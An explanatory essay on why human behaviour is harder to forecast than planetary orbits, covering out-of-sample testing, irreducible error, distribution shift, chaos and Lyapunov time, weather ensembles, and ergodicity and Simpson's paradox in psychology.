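# Why human behaviour is harder to predict than stable physical systems: differences between people, change over time and adaptation

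## What must stay the same for past observations to predict new cases?

Predicting human behaviour means using records of what people have done to forecast what they, or other people, will do next. Banks forecast which borrowers will repay, and judges forecast which defendants will return for trial. These forecasts are often useful, but they are also often wrong, and they are much less reliable than those of astronomers, who can date an eclipse decades ahead. Salganik and Narayanan (2024) note in *Limits to prediction*, a Princeton course reading, that researchers and companies have made optimistic claims about predicting everything from crimes to earthquakes, and that the best accuracies in the literature fall well short of those claims. Some physical events, such as earthquakes, are therefore hard to predict too, but human behaviour presents further difficulties because people differ from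 one another, change over time, and adjust to their surroundings, including to forecasts about them.

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that turns known facts about a new case, called features, into a forecast. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which modellers forecast children's school grades at age fifteen. The features are 12,942 survey responses about each child and their family, collected between birth and age nine. The past cases are 2,121 children whose grades the modellers could see, and the new cases are other children.

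### Testing a model on unseen cases

A close fit to past cases is weak evidence that a rule will predict new ones, because a rule with enough features can match chance patterns that won't recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. To check for it, modellers fit the rule to some of the cases and test its forecasts on the rest, which is called out-of-sample testing. When data are scarce, they repeat this with a different portion held back each time, until every case has been used for testing (cross-validation). The tutorial *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* points out that researchers in medicine and psychology have often called a model predictive when it merely fits one dataset. Such models usually fail to generalise to new individuals.

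The usual score for forecasts of a quantity is the out-of-sample R². Take the gap between forecast and outcome for each unseen case, square it, and average. Then do the same for a lazy rival that ignores the features and always guesses the average of the past cases:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ rival's mean squared error)

A score of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means the features did not improve them. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) stress in *The out-of-sample R²* that the score has no lower limit, whereas the R² that most textbooks teach, which is computed on the same data used to fit the model, runs from 0 to 1.

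A low score may reflect too little data rather than unpredictable people. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. Suppose ten features truly account for 20% of the variation in some outcome, and a modeller has 100 cases. With ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum of features, the expected out-of-sample R² is only about 0.09, even if the cases are spread as favourably as possible. With twenty features and the same true 20%, it drops slightly below zero. Tipton also applied the formulas to a published attempt to predict personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 people. Least squares could not have been expected to do better there than predicting the average for everyone, but ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero, could.

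### The assumption that new cases resemble old ones

Out-of-sample testing shows only how well a model predicts cases like those used to build it, because the held-back cases come from the same data set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explicitly assumes that each past case is drawn from a single distribution, which also describes the whole population of future cases.

If past and new cases come from the same distribution, surprisingly few past cases are enough to find a rule that predicts new ones well. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning in 1984, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recommends it to anyone interested in learning from experience. Under the theory, if we choose from a million candidate rules one that makes no mistakes on about 370 random cases, we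 can be 99% confident that it will be wrong on at most 5% of further cases from the same distribution. This holds whatever the subject matter.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a similar result for track records. If a forecaster's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average across a population of events, their average error will be less than 0.05 in at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 events from that population. A good record is therefore evidence that a forecaster is accurate, but only for cases from the same population.

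Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no reasoning can justify the assumption that new cases will resemble past ones. Bread has nourished us before, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Logic cannot prove that it will, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already supposes "that the future will resemble the past". Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, surveys the many attempts to solve it and the considerable number of philosophers who think it has no solution. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to statistics, arguing that Valiant's guarantee is circular because the same-distribution assumption "already contains the empirical content that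 the record was supposed to supply".

Hume's doubt applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to tomorrow's election, so it doesn't separate people from planets. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a formulation that is more useful for this comparison, in which each induction rests on its own local, empirical assumption rather than on a single principle of uniformity. An astronomer assumes that gravity will keep its strength, while a lender assumes that next year's borrowers will repay at the same rate as last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. Both assumptions go beyond the evidence, but it is much easier to think of ways the lender's could be wrong.

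### Irreducible error and learning error

Even when the assumption holds perfectly, forecasts miss. Lundberg and colleagues, who used the idea to organise interviews with families, split the miss into two parts. Take all the people who share the same value on every feature. A model has no way to tell them apart, so it must give them all the same forecast, and the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the group's true average outcome. An individual's outcome can differ from that average, and the model's forecast can differ from it too. Written out:

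$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] \;=\; E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] \;+\; E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

Y is the outcome, X the features, f̂(X) the forecast, and E an average over people and over the samples the model might have learned from. E[Y | X] is the true average outcome in the group of people with features X, and Var(Y | X) is the spread of individual outcomes around it. The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which remains even if every forecast equals the group's true average. The second is the learning error, which comes from estimating those averages wrongly. There is no cross-term because individual deviations from the average cancel out within each group.

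Suppose that 30% of a group of people with identical features vote in local elections, and that voting is scored as 1 and staying home as 0. The best single forecast is 0.3, which misses each voter by 0.7 and each non-voter by 0.3. Its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A model that forecasts 0.4 adds a learning error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01, for a total of 0.22. Data on more people of this kind could remove the 0.01 but not the 0.21.

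The word "irreducible" can mislead, because the error depends on which features are recorded as well as on the people. Suppose a survey adds a question about whether the person voted last time, and the answers divide the group into equal halves with turnouts of 10% and 50%. The irreducible error falls to the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17, only because the forecaster knows more about the same people. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) argues that any claim that lives are unpredictable is therefore conditional on the information available. No one can tell from the remaining error how much is due to chance and how much to facts nobody recorded.

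Adding features lowers the irreducible error but may raise the learning error, because fewer cases share the same combination of features. Even if each of the 12,942 survey responses were a plain yes or no, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every combination would have no cases, so the model would have to estimate the average outcome for that combination from cases that are only roughly similar. Adding cases, by contrast, lowers only the learning error.

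### When the distribution shifts

If a close race for mayor raises the group's true turnout from 30% to 60% while the model's forecast stays at 40%, the irreducible error becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the learning error becomes (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. The total error rises from 0.22 to 0.28. A better-trained model that had learned the old 30% exactly would do worse, with an error of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. More data from the quiet years would not have helped, because it would have kept the forecast at 30%.

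Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) distinguishes a change in the mix of features from a change in the relationship between features and outcome. It illustrates the first kind with a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained only on people aged 25 or under, the model was right for 66% of the general population. A new model trained on people of all ages was right for 73%.

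A changed relationship is harder to notice, because the new cases can look just like the old ones. Hume also saw this possibility, writing that the secret nature of bodies "may change, without any change in their sensible qualities". In another test by Cai and colleagues, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland. People with the same recorded features had different chances of being employed in the two states. The model lacked a feature for education, and Marylanders tend to have more education. Adding that feature raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, even though the model was still trained only on West Virginians. Whether a relationship has changed therefore depends on which features the model includes, just as irreducible error does. The researchers could fix the model easily because they had left education out on purpose.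 A forecaster who sees the same drop in accuracy in practice has to guess what is missing, and it may be something no census records.

With people, the same-distribution assumption can fail in three ways. The first is through heterogeneity, which means differences between people, or between settings, in how a cause produces an effect. Within one population, differences that the features do not capture add to the irreducible error. When someone applies the model to another population, these differences can cause distribution shift, as in Maryland.

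People also change as they age, and whole societies change as habits and prices move. These changes affect long-range forecasts most. Yan and Rahal remark that it is easier to forecast someone's vote at the next election than the same person's vote three elections later. A snapshot of many people cannot stand in for one person's history unless the process is ergodic, meaning that the two give the same averages.

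People also adapt, changing their behaviour in response to a changed environment, incentive, rule or forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives an example from American courts, which use models to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. If a county introduces services that make rearrest less likely, a model trained on older records will continue to overestimate the risk. Koepke and Robinson, who drew attention to this problem in 2018, called the results "zombie predictions". A forecast can also influence what people do, which is called performativity. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a patient who learns of a high risk of heart attack may take up habits and treatments that lower it.

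Broader samples and better features help with differences between people, and fresh data help with slow change. Adaptation to a new rule is harder to handle because the data a forecaster needs may not exist until the rule is in force.

### A further case or a new context

The context of a behaviour is the population, place, time and rules under which it is observed. Forecasting another case in a familiar context requires only that the context stay the same. If the context is new, forecasters need to know how the change will affect behaviour, and the old records may contain no information about that.

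*General Social Agents* (2025) illustrates the gap between predicting familiar cases and predicting new ones with the dictator game, an experiment in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another. A model trained on games with $20 at stake may forecast the next $20 game well but fail when the stake is $5, because the stake never varied in the training data and so they don't show how it affects giving. A public goods game differs even more. Several players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits them all, and a player's best choice can depend on what the others are likely to do, unlike in the dictator game.

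Some models can predict cases very different from those already observed. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) contrasts rules learned from examples, which generalise to new cases from the same distribution, with explanatory theories, which can extrapolate to other distributions. Its examples of such theories come from physics, where they can be used to predict the death of a star or the bending of light around a massive object without any past cases to learn from.

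## Why can planets be predicted so well, and where does that end?

Astronomers can predict where the planets will be because the rule they learned from past observations still holds, and they need very few facts about each new case to apply it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that both of these are surprising. His example was Galileo's discovery that two rocks dropped at the same moment from the same height reach the ground together.

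### Two kinds of invariance

A relationship is invariant if it stays the same when place, time or other circumstances change. Galileo's result holds in Pisa and everywhere else on Earth, and is as true today as it was in his lifetime. Wigner thought physics would be impossible without this invariance across place and time.

The result also holds whether or not it is raining, whether the rocks fall indoors or from a tower, and whoever drops them. Wigner called this an invariance too, but he saw no general principle behind it. Experimenters have to find out which conditions matter for each phenomenon. Galileo made his task easier by using fairly heavy bodies, since air would have slowed a feather. The employment model that lost accuracy between West Virginia and Maryland had neither invariance, since both the place and an omitted condition, education, made a difference.

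Even a law that holds at all times and places is not enough to make a prediction. No one could deduce from the law of gravity alone that the Earth exists, or where it is now. Wigner concluded that laws of nature allow prediction "only under exceptional circumstances", when we know all the relevant facts about the present. For planets, the relevant facts are few and astronomers can measure them all.

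### From a few observations to a whole orbit

Newton's law gives the force between the Sun, of mass M, and a planet of mass m at distance r:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

G is a constant. Dividing the force by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, temperature, chemistry or history. If we know a planet's position and velocity, we can use the acceleration to work out both a moment later, and then repeat the step as often as we like.

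Describing a planet's position takes three numbers, and describing its velocity takes three more. A telescope shows a planet's direction but not its distance, so each sighting gives two angles. Three well-spaced sightings are generally enough to find all six numbers.

Take Mars at its closest to the Sun, when it is 206.65 million km away and moving at 26.5 km per second, at right angles to the line joining it to the Sun. Newton's law implies that speed v and distance r are related by

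$$v^2 = GM\left(\frac{2}{r}-\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

where a is half the length of the orbit's long axis. For the Sun, GM is 1.327 × 10¹¹ km³/s². Solving for a gives 228 million km, so the far end of the orbit must be about 249 million km from the Sun. The time for one lap is 2π√(a³/GM), which comes to 687 days. Observations from a single stretch of the orbit have given us its size, its shape and the timing of every later lap.

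The calculation works for later orbits because Mars's motion does not change G or the Sun's mass. Publishing the forecast also has no effect on Mars.

According to Wigner, Newton could verify his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it proved accurate to within less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. An overfitted rule, by contrast, predicts new observations less accurately than it fits the ones it was built from.

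### Forces small enough to ignore

Mars would follow this ellipse exactly only if it were alone with the Sun. The planets also pull on one another, but weakly, because even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, as the astronomer Jacques Laskar explains in *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012). At its closest, Jupiter pulls on the Earth about 18,000 times more weakly than the Sun does. Astronomers can therefore start from the ellipse and add small corrections. They can treat the planets as points, except when modelling the Earth and Moon, and can leave out the Sun's gradual loss of mass.

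Sometimes the corrections were wrong. In 1625 Kepler compared old and new records of Jupiter and Saturn and found that both planets had strayed from their expected positions. Euler and Lagrange each tried to calculate the drift from Newton's law and made mistakes. Laplace at first blamed passing comets. Wright recounts in *The Final Piece in the Solar System-Stability Puzzle?* how Laplace later traced the drift to the two planets' pull on each other. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, the cause was an undiscovered planet, Neptune. Astronomers kept the law of gravity both times and corrected either the calculation or the list of bodies.

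Kepler's comparison also shows that astronomical data can stay useful for centuries. He used positions recorded by Ptolemy in the second century and by the astronomers Regiomontanus and Walther around 1460 and 1500. Loan records from the same period would be of very little use to a modern bank trying to understand its borrowers.

The forces we can ignore depend on how far ahead we want to predict. The Sun's loss of mass is negligible now, but the Sun will lose mass much faster when it becomes a giant star, billions of years from now. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) finds that if the Sun sheds this mass in clumps, the orbits of the outer planets could start to become unstable before the shedding ends.

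### Chaos and Lyapunov time

There is a more basic limit. In a chaotic system, a small error about the present state grows exponentially. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here ε₀ is the initial error, ε(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive if the system is chaotic. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

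In *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989), Laskar showed that the Solar System is chaotic. The only realistic step-by-step simulation of the whole system at the time covered 4,400 years, because Mercury moves so fast that the computer had to advance about half a day at a time. Laskar averaged out the planets' individual laps and kept only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of their orbits. This let him advance 500 years at a time and run the equations back over 200 million years. He found a Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold, of about 5 million years, a figure that direct simulations later confirmed. He concluded that the orbits of the inner planets, including the Earth, become unpredictable within a few tens of millions of years. The outer giants are less sensitive, with a Lyapunov time of 10 to 20 million years according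 to *Formation of stable exoplanetary systems around pulsars by capture* (2026).

Suppose we know a planet's position to within 1 cm. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.5 × 10¹³ times as much. The error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every Lyapunov time, so it reaches the Earth–Sun distance after about 30 Lyapunov times (the natural logarithm of 1.5 × 10¹³ is 30.3). *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (Zeebe, 2015) puts the Lyapunov time of the inner planets at 3 to 5 million years, so this takes 90 to 150 million years. Most of the growth comes at the end: the error is 220 metres after ten Lyapunov times, about 4,900 km after twenty and 107 million km after thirty. Over the next century, it grows too little to affect an eclipse forecast.

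Measuring the planets a thousand times more precisely would barely extend how far ahead we can predict their positions, although this formula gives a gain of seven Lyapunov times, or about 35 million years. In an interview with Li and Zhao (2026), *Exploring the chaotic future and the deterministic past of the Solar System*, Laskar put the practical limit at about 60 million years and attributed it to large asteroids, mainly Ceres and Vesta. These asteroids pull slightly on the planets, and errors about their motion grow tenfold in less than 50,000 years. A thousandfold improvement is three factors of ten, so it would postpone the loss of the asteroids' positions by at most 150,000 years and move the limit for the planets from 60 million years to at most 60.15 million.

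Passing stars may also shorten the horizon. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, ran 100 copies of the Solar System backwards, shifting each body by up to 2 cm. They measured how long it took for the copies to differ in the Earth's eccentricity (how far its orbit departs from a circle) by a tenth of its average value. With only the Sun, the planets and Pluto, this took 77 million years. Adding five large asteroids cut it to 67 million, and then adding passing stars cut it to 62 million. The stars act mainly by disturbing the giant planets, which then disturb the Earth.

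But Kaib and Raymond's model left out the Moon and the slight bulge at the Sun's equator. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, included both in 384 simulations with passing stars. In 383 of them, the Earth's orbit matched a simulation without them for more than 56 million years. The exception included an extremely close encounter for which there is no evidence. When Zeebe and Hernandez removed the Moon and the bulge, the orbits diverged much sooner. So passing stars probably matter less than Kaib and Raymond's figures suggest, at least over the period for which anyone can calculate the Earth's orbit reliably.

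Beyond the horizon, astronomers can still forecast probabilities. Zeebe simulated the next five billion years 1,600 times, moving Mercury's starting position by 1.75 mm from one run to the next. Mercury hit Venus or the Sun in ten runs, about 0.6%, but the Earth's orbit stayed stable in all of them. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023) explain in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* how orbits with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years can last for billions. Some combinations of the orbits' properties change very slowly and keep the planets from wandering far. The fast chaos affects a planet's position along its orbit much more than the orbit's shape. Astronomers can therefore lose track of the Earth's position and still be confident that it won't hit Venus, much as an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

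### Weather forecasts and their horizon

The laws governing the movement of air, heat and water are also known and do not change from week to week, but forecasters can predict the weather only days ahead. They cannot measure the whole atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) deals with this by running each forecast many times from slightly different starting points, called an ensemble. One of its scores compares the ensemble with a forecast based only on the usual weather for the time of year, with 0% meaning no improvement and 100% a perfect forecast. ECMWF reported that in 2024, for the first time, its forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km above Europe kept a score above 25% for more than ten days ahead.

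Five-day forecasts of temperature near the ground in the American Midwest had a typical error of 2.74°C in 2025, according to *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026). That is 0.47 times the region's usual departure from the seasonal normal. Subtracting the square of 0.47 from 1 gives roughly 0.78, which we can read as an out-of-sample R² with the seasonal normal as the baseline. For tropical cyclones, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports an average position error of just under 150 km three days ahead, the lowest so far.

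ECMWF now also runs forecasting models that learned from past weather instead of solving the physical equations. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that their errors are 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based system's for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Haiden and colleagues found that the learned models' upper-air forecasts stayed as accurate as the physics-based system's for only about a third of a day longer, and that this advantage tended to shrink unless ECMWF retrained the models on recent data. The learned models also start from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

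Forecasting the weather three or four weeks ahead remains very difficult. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's advisory committee saw no robust gain in skill at that range for unusually warm summer weather or cold winter weather.

### An uncertain state and a changing rule

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because we don't know the present state exactly, although the law that turns this state into the next one stays fixed. In the mayoral race example, the forecaster knew every feature of the voters exactly, but the relationship between those features and turnout had changed. A better thermometer can improve a weather forecast, but more precise records of voters' ages and incomes would not have shown that the race had become close.

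When a system follows a fixed law, forecasters can also estimate how far to trust their forecasts. Zeebe calculates the prediction horizon for planets from the initial error and the Lyapunov time. Weather forecasters measure how far the runs in an ensemble spread apart, and ECMWF checks whether that spread matches the actual errors on average. This method would not show when a turnout model trained in quiet years might fail, because even a thousand runs with slightly different ages and incomes would all use the voting patterns of those years.

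Old records of weather and planetary motion remain useful for testing a corrected model, as Kepler's did. But after people change how they respond to something, some old records describe a relationship that no longer exists. Human affairs may also be chaotic, since a chance meeting can change a career, and that chaos would add to the difficulty.

### Shielded and engineered conditions

Planets are unusually regular even among physical systems. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* that regular behaviour needs a "nomological machine", a fairly fixed arrangement of parts with fairly stable capacities, in an environment stable enough for it to run repeatedly. The planetary system is a natural example, but people built most of the others, such as laboratory experiments. Wigner similarly argued that physicists can foresee how radars and nuclear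 reactors will behave because they built these machines so that all the relevant facts would be known.

These machines also need shielding from outside influences. A planet follows Kepler's ellipse only if no other large body disturbs it, and Cartwright reads the discovery of Neptune as correcting astronomers' description of the shielding. The physicist Richard Feynman took it as a sign of how much a correct law can reveal. Both readings fit the history, since astronomers had to notice that their list of planets was incomplete and use the law of gravitation to calculate where Neptune was.

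The Solar System is shielded partly by the distance between its planets. Laskar told Li and Zhao that it began with many more planets, which collided until those left were far enough apart to stay clear of one another for billions of years. Engineers shield their systems deliberately. Cartwright writes in *Introduction*, a short defence of her book *The Dappled World*, that the builders of a microchip screen out every influence they cannot model. She adds that the regularities are unreliable when the shielding is imperfect.

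Cartwright goes further and doubts that the laws of physics apply everywhere. We have tested them only in situations where the theory can describe everything that happens, so in her view we have no good evidence that they hold elsewhere. One objection is that a complete theory could describe everything, and that the gaps are in our knowledge. She accepts that this is possible but thinks the patchy record of science makes it less likely than her own view. The dispute makes little practical difference to a forecaster, whose prediction will be wrong in either case if something the model leaves out interferes.

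Cartwright's comparison between electric charge and irritability is more useful here. Physicists can establish that a body is charged without waiting for it to repel another one. They know exactly how strong the force will be and have a rule for adding it to other forces. Cartwright describes herself as irritable and says her children and colleagues know this from hundreds of occasions. But they can't measure her irritability independently of those occasions, and they have no formula that combines it with a bad night's sleep and a missed train to predict when she will lose her temper.

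## How much do people differ from one another and from themselves?

Cartwright's colleagues learned that she is irritable by watching her on hundreds of occasions. Psychologists, doctors and lenders more often observe many people once or a few times each, and use the results to forecast what one person will do. This works if the differences between people match the changes within one person over time, but often they don't.

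### Averages over people and averages over time

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*, use a spreadsheet of 100 people by 100 days to illustrate the problem. Each row is a person, each column is a day, and each cell holds that person's minutes of exercise on that day. The average of a column describes the whole group on one day, while the average of a row describes one person over 100 days.

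In an ergodic process, these two kinds of average are equal. If x(i, t) is the value for person i on day t, then for every person j and every day s

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x(i,s) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x(j,t)$$

when the number of people N and the number of days T are both very large. The spread of the values must match too, and so must the correlations between one variable and another. Human behaviour rarely comes close. If 20% of a population smoked and smoking were ergodic, Heino and colleagues point out, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

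The idea comes from physics. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, compare people in an ergodic process to particles in a gas, which are interchangeable except for their position and momentum. The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought the concept into his own field with *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), "idiographic" meaning concerned with single individuals. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates the two conditions that a process with normally distributed values must meet:

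- Homogeneity: every person follows exactly the same model, with the same averages and the same links between variables.
- Stationarity: the statistical features of the process do not change over time. There is no trend and no cycle, and today's value depends on yesterday's in the same way throughout.

Learning and development almost always break the stationarity condition, because people get better or worse at things. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of a student learning calculus, who is likely to be more frustrated in the first weeks than later. They add that a process can be roughly stationary over a short enough period, so whether the condition holds depends on how long we observe the person.

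The assumption of homogeneity, that the same pattern holds for everyone, fails just as easily. Hamaker and Schuurman describe research on schoolchildren who reported, task by task, how hard they had tried and how much in control they felt. Some children tried harder after feeling in control, while others relaxed. A single forecast of how feeling in control affects a child's effort would be wrong for one of these groups.

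### Three typists

When a process isn't ergodic, the result for a group can be the opposite of the result for every person in it. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship across a whole population reverses within all its subgroups or individuals. In a standard example, three typists each type at three speeds, measured in words per minute, and we count their errors per page.

| Typist | Slower than usual | Usual speed | Faster than usual |
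|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 wpm, 8 errors | 40 wpm, 10 errors | 50 wpm, 12 errors |
| Ben | 50 wpm, 5 errors | 60 wpm, 7 errors | 70 wpm, 9 errors |
| Chloe | 70 wpm, 2 errors | 80 wpm, 4 errors | 90 wpm, 6 errors |

Among the typists at their usual speeds, every extra 20 words per minute goes with three fewer errors. But each typist makes two more errors for every 10 words per minute they speed up. Combining all nine results doesn't reveal this increase, because a straight line fitted to them still slopes downwards, by 0.8 errors for every 10 words per minute.

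Suppose Ana's manager asks her to type at 60 words per minute. The comparison between people suggests she will make 7 errors per page, like Ben. If her own pattern continues, she will make 14.

The comparison between people is still useful for hiring. If an applicant normally types 80 words per minute, about 4 errors per page is a sensible forecast. That forecast fails for Ana because she would be changing her speed without changing her skill. Borsboom and Haslbeck attribute the reversal to a third variable, typing ability, because better typists are both faster and more accurate. A model that included ability could avoid the mistake, just as the employment model in Maryland improved once it included education.

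Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, think such reversals are more common than psychologists assume. In a simulation they cite, 1.67% of random tables relating three yes-or-no variables showed a full reversal. Real data aren't random tables, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the paradox occurs in research on people. Even without a full reversal, forecasts will be off if the link between two variables is weaker in individuals than in the group.

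### The same correlations in groups and in individuals

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations across people with correlations within each person over time in six existing data sets. Five contained repeated reports of mood or behaviour, and the sixth contained heart recordings. The within-person analyses covered 63 to 535 people per data set. In one data set, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings on their phones four times a day for 30 days.

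The researchers grouped the same numbers by occasion and by person. All the answers from one occasion formed a cross-section of the group, like a column in Heino's spreadsheet, and all those from one person formed a time series, like a row. The researchers then calculated each correlation once per cross-section and once per person.

The correlation between fear and avoidance of activities averaged 0.46 in the cross-sections but half that, 0.23, within individuals. It also varied about twice as much between individuals as between cross-sections (standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.11). Fisher and colleagues found no relationship in some people. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, interprets the same results as showing a negative correlation in a few people, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

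Some of this variation must be chance, because each correlation is estimated from limited data. But with about 130 independent reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.08. Reports made a few hours apart are not fully independent, since a bad morning can carry over into the afternoon. Removing this carry-over reduced the observed standard deviation only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.21. Most of the variation therefore seems to reflect real differences between people.

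For all nine correlations examined in the paper, the standard deviation was 2.1 to 4 times as large across individuals as across cross-sections. The abstract describes this as a gap in variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance was about 4 to 16 times as large.

This ratio is easy to misread. The cross-sections contain mostly the same people, so the group correlation unsurprisingly changes little from one occasion to the next. A researcher could mistake such a steady result for a precise description of each person, when it is a precise description of the group.

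The group results sometimes described the average person well. For four of the nine correlations, all between positive and negative mood, the average correlation within individuals was close to the average across individuals. In one data set the figures were −0.58 and −0.50. Average levels matched more closely, to within 7% for 14 of the 15 variables.

A group's average change over time can also fail to describe its members. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, plot three years of weekly symptoms for 267 people who were all depressed at the start. Most had large ups and downs, and the average curve seemed to fit very few of them. A doctor who used that curve to predict a patient's next year would usually get the details wrong.

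### Brain activity that reverses between levels

The largest of these comparisons, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), analysed brain scans of 4,423 young people taken while they performed a stopping task. In each of 360 trials, they saw an arrow and had to press a button showing its direction, but in 60 of the trials a stop signal followed the arrow and they had to withhold the press.

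No one can directly observe how long it takes to stop an action, because a successful stop produces no response to time. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate this duration for each stop trial, then examined how it related to brain activity at the two levels.

People who were slower to stop on average had less activity across much of the brain during successful stops. But on trials where a given person was slower than usual, activity was higher in many frontal and parietal regions. In five of the 14 brain networks examined, the association between stopping time and activity was clearly negative across people and clearly positive within them. From the first result alone, a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that a person stops faster on trials with more activity in these networks.

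The stopping times came from a model, which might itself have produced the reversal. Mistry and colleagues therefore also looked at how quickly people pressed the button in ordinary trials, which the computer had timed directly. In several brain areas, the associations again had opposite signs at the two levels.

The patterns within people also varied from person to person. After a run of trials with no stop signal, 1,936 participants increasingly expected one, while the other 2,487 expected it less and less. In half of the networks, slower stopping went with more activity in one group and less in the other. Averaging the within-person results hid this difference, just as comparing people with one another had hidden the within-person result.

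These associations were all small, so nobody could use any of them to predict a particular person's stopping time accurately from a scan. The reversals would mislead someone trying to predict what will happen when one person's brain activity changes.

### When group results do apply to individuals

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Taken literally, that would rule out such generalisation in nearly all of psychology and much of medicine. Adolf and Fried replied in a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, that the requirement is too strict. They argued that processes can be more or less ergodic, and that some become ergodic once researchers account for the ways in which people differ or change. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence. Among typists of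 equal skill, for example, comparing people at different speeds would give the same answer as watching one person speed up.

Researchers don't always need to measure the differences. Adolf and Fried point out that random assignment can deal with unmeasured ones. Suppose a manager tells a randomly chosen half of a large office to type 10 words per minute faster than usual. The two halves are alike in skill, apart from chance, so the faster half will make about two more errors per page. This is the correct within-person answer, even though nobody was observed at two speeds. It works because the average of everyone's individual effects equals the difference between the two group averages:

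$$\text{average}(Y_{\text{fast}} - Y_{\text{usual}}) = \text{average}(Y_{\text{fast}}) - \text{average}(Y_{\text{usual}})$$

Here Y is a person's number of errors at each speed. The equation gives the average effect but not how much individual effects vary around it. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, use invented data to show that an average gain can be the same whether or not everyone improves. In one set, all 50 people do better in a second test than in the first, with an average gain of 57 points. In another, the average gain is the same and still far too large to be due to chance, but six people do worse. Speelman and McGann recommend that researchers report how many people in a sample show an effect as well as its average size.

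Fisher and colleagues also argue that without ergodicity there is "no reliable connection" between statistics about a sample and statistics about its members. This seems too strong, because some correlations in their own data are close to the same for the group and the average individual. Borsboom and Haslbeck add that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, without taking a long series of measurements on each person.

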